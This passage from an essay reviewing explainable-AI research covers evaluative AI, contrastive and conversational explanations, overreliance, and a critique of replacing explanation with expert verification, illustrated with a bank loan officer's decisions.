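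Miller proposes "evaluative AI", which gives no recommendation, or at most narrows the options to a manageable number. The person chooses which options to examine, and the software supplies evidence for and against each. The loan officer who leaned towards refusing could ask for the case for granting the loan and learn that the applicant has never missed a payment in eight years. Miller bases the design on research into how experts decide. They usually start with a few likely options from intuition, and the good ones then look for evidence both for and against their favourite. A recommendation can make people fixate on one option before they have done this.

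He intends the design for medium- and high-stakes decisions that a person is accountable for and that come up rarely enough to leave time for exploring the options. It doesn't suit an officer with 200 files to get through in a morning.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) tested the central part of the proposal. Participants read 20 facts about a person and estimated the probability that the person earned more than the median income. Kornowicz wanted to imitate rare decisions with something at stake, so participants judged only four people and could earn a bonus of up to 6 pounds on top of a fixed 3 pounds. The bonus depended on the squared distance between their estimate and the truth. Saying 80% for someone who did earn more than the median gave an error of 0.2² = 0.04, whereas always saying 50% gave an error of 0.25 and no bonus.

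Kornowicz randomly assigned participants to five groups. One worked alone, one saw the AI's estimate, one saw the evidence for and against without the estimate, and one saw both. The fifth group used Miller's design, which had one button for the evidence in favour and one for the evidence against, and saw nothing until they clicked. Kornowicz expected this group to make the best decisions, but found no significant improvement. Participants engaged only superficially with the evidence.

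This may not have been a fair test of the proposal. The "evidence" consisted of SHAP values, which Kornowicz sorted into facts that raised the model's estimate and facts that lowered it. SHAP values describe what influenced the model, so a participant who looked at all of them could more or less reconstruct the recommendation that the design was supposed to withhold. By contrast, Prudence in Miller's example knows something about the decision itself. The participants were also laypeople, whereas Miller hopes to make better use of expertise.

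An earlier experiment by Le and colleagues, which Kornowicz describes, had the opposite result. Participants classified house prices as low, medium or high from six facts. They made better decisions, and took no longer, when they were shown evidence for each option and no recommendation. Kornowicz suggests several reasons for the difference, including that Le and colleagues showed some evidence by default, so nobody could ignore it entirely. With one result on each side, it is too early to say whether withholding the recommendation helps.

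There is also some evidence that withholding the recommendation helps people learn. Kornowicz cites Gajos and Mamykina's finding that people who saw an explanation but no recommendation made better decisions and learned more about the task. People with no answer to copy have to work one out from the explanation, so they are more likely to remember the reasoning.

### Addressing the reader's likely mistake

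A contrastive explanation gives the reason the AI chose one answer rather than another. If the reader would probably have given the other answer, the explanation can address her mistake directly. Suppose the software recommends granting a loan to a man who has just changed jobs, and the bank's officers tend to refuse such applicants. The ordinary chart would list debt, job tenure and account history. A contrastive explanation would read: "You may be worried about his new job. He moved to a better-paid post in the same trade, and borrowers who do that repay as reliably as others."

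This is attractive for training, because an officer who learns why her rule of thumb fails can do without the software next time. Researchers would have to test her decisions with the AI switched off to find out whether she has learned it.

But the explanation depends on the software guessing correctly about both the applicant and what worries the officer. If she was never worried about the job, the explanation doesn't address what she wanted to know. If the software is wrong about the applicant, the explanation counters the very doubt that would have kept her from approving a bad loan. Miller objects to contrastive explanations on similar grounds. They give reasons for the machine's recommendation and against the alternatives, so a reader who disagrees never sees the case for her own answer.

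### Explanations in conversation

If different readers need different things from an explanation, they might do better by asking questions. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this on a task very close to the loan example. The 306 participants read 11 facts about an applicant and judged whether he was creditworthy, then saw the AI's advice and could change their answer.

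The explanations came from five existing methods. Participants could find out, for example, which facts mattered most, the smallest change to the applicant's profile that would reverse the prediction, and what the model would predict for a profile they had edited. Some participants saw all the methods on a dashboard, while others chose questions in a chat to get explanations. In another version, a language model ran the chat, so people could type whatever they liked and get fluent replies.

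Compared with the dashboard, the chat somewhat improved people's understanding of the AI and their trust in it. But people clearly overrelied on the AI with both, and the language model made this worse. He et al. suspect the cause is the same illusion of explanatory depth that Chromik et al. had looked for. Someone who gets clear answers to several questions may well feel that she has examined the matter thoroughly.

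Fok and Weld's account fits this result well. All five methods explain the model, but none can show whether the applicant will repay, so talking to such a system would not help the officer check its advice.

All participants also gave an answer before seeing the AI's, the same "update" design that Buçinca and colleagues had used as a form of cognitive forcing. This clearly did not eliminate overreliance. It may have reduced it, but the study had no group without this step for comparison.

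Such attempts have had mixed results overall. Among the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, interventions improved appropriate reliance in seven, made it worse in five and had no clear effect in six. Twenty of the studies tested novices, so there is very little evidence on how these designs would work for an experienced loan officer.

### Should verification replace explanation?

Some researchers reject explainable AI because of such results. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a paper with nearly 50 authors, argues that explainable AI rests on false assumptions and should give way to verification. Its criticism covers only explanations that a separate method, such as LIME, produces after the fact for a complex model to win users' trust. It doesn't object to simple models that people can read directly, and it accepts that developers can use methods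 like LIME to find bugs.

They list five assumptions that they consider false:

- Users need to understand an algorithm's inner workings in order to trust it, or at least benefit from doing so.
- AI systems reason in ways similar to people.
- Knowledge comes largely from computing over data. They reply that people gain most of theirs by communicating with each other.
- An AI can produce reliable knowledge without continuing feedback from human experts.
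- Explanations lead people to the right amount of trust.

The last of these matters most for decisions, and many of the experiments in earlier sections support the doubts about it. The third and fourth are about how knowledge arises in general, so a bank could reject both and still find that a chart helped its officers.

Afroogh and colleagues also offer a logical argument against explaining a complicated model with a simpler one. If the simple model matches the complicated one completely, the complicated one was never a black box and needed no separate explanation. If it doesn't, the explanation is partly false or incomplete, and a third model is needed to explain how the first two are related, and so on without end. But an explanation doesn't have to match the whole model to be useful. A street map leaves out nearly everything about a city, yet a traveller doesn't need a second map to explain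 it. She only needs it to be right about the streets, which she can test by walking down a few of them. Similarly, a bank can measure how well an explanation matches its model in the respects it cares about.

One proposal is to have qualified experts test AI systems against known facts and real outcomes, certify them, and keep auditing them, instead of giving users explanations. The proposal draws a comparison with paracetamol, which doctors have prescribed for decades without fully understanding how it works, because trials showed that it was effective. Patients rely on the doctor and the trials rather than on an explanation of how the drug works.

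This is sensible advice about whether to use a system at all, but "verification" here means something different than it does for Fok and Weld. Afroogh and colleagues want experts to check outputs and certify the system, while Fok and Weld want the person making the decision to be able to check the answer in front of her. If experts certify that the bank's software is right about 80% of applicants, that is useful to the officer, but she still doesn't know whether this applicant is among the other 20%. Experts could check every output, as Afroogh and colleagues also suggest for some uses, but the officer is supposed to be that expert, and she needs something to check it with.

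The maze experiment is therefore the best reply to their case. The highlighted path helped people reject wrong answers, even though it doesn't describe how the AI works. It doesn't have to be faithful to the AI's reasoning or make people trust the AI, and it doesn't assume that humans and machines reason alike. So the argument counts heavily against explanations of the model, but hardly at all against explanations that make an answer easier to check.

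Afroogh and colleagues consider another objection, that experts could check the explanations instead of discarding them. They answer that an expert who endorses an unfaithful explanation only lends authority to a falsehood. That is right if the explanation is meant to describe the model, but it doesn't apply to the encyclopedia sentence about Einstein, which an expert can check without knowing anything about the AI.

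Some of their evidence is also weaker than they make it sound. They cite Jabbour and colleagues' finding that clinicians became less accurate when shown a biased model with explanations. But accuracy fell at least as much without explanations, so the explanations failed to prevent the drop but didn't cause it. They also present the statement that people treat explanations as "a general signal of competence" as a result of Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, but in the original it summarises earlier research. And they list Miller's evaluative AI among "proven approaches" that work better than explanations, although Kornowicz had found no significant improvement from it.

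Certification can't serve the other purposes of an explanation either. To find a mistake in his file, a refused applicant still needs to know why he was refused, even if he knows that experts have approved the software.
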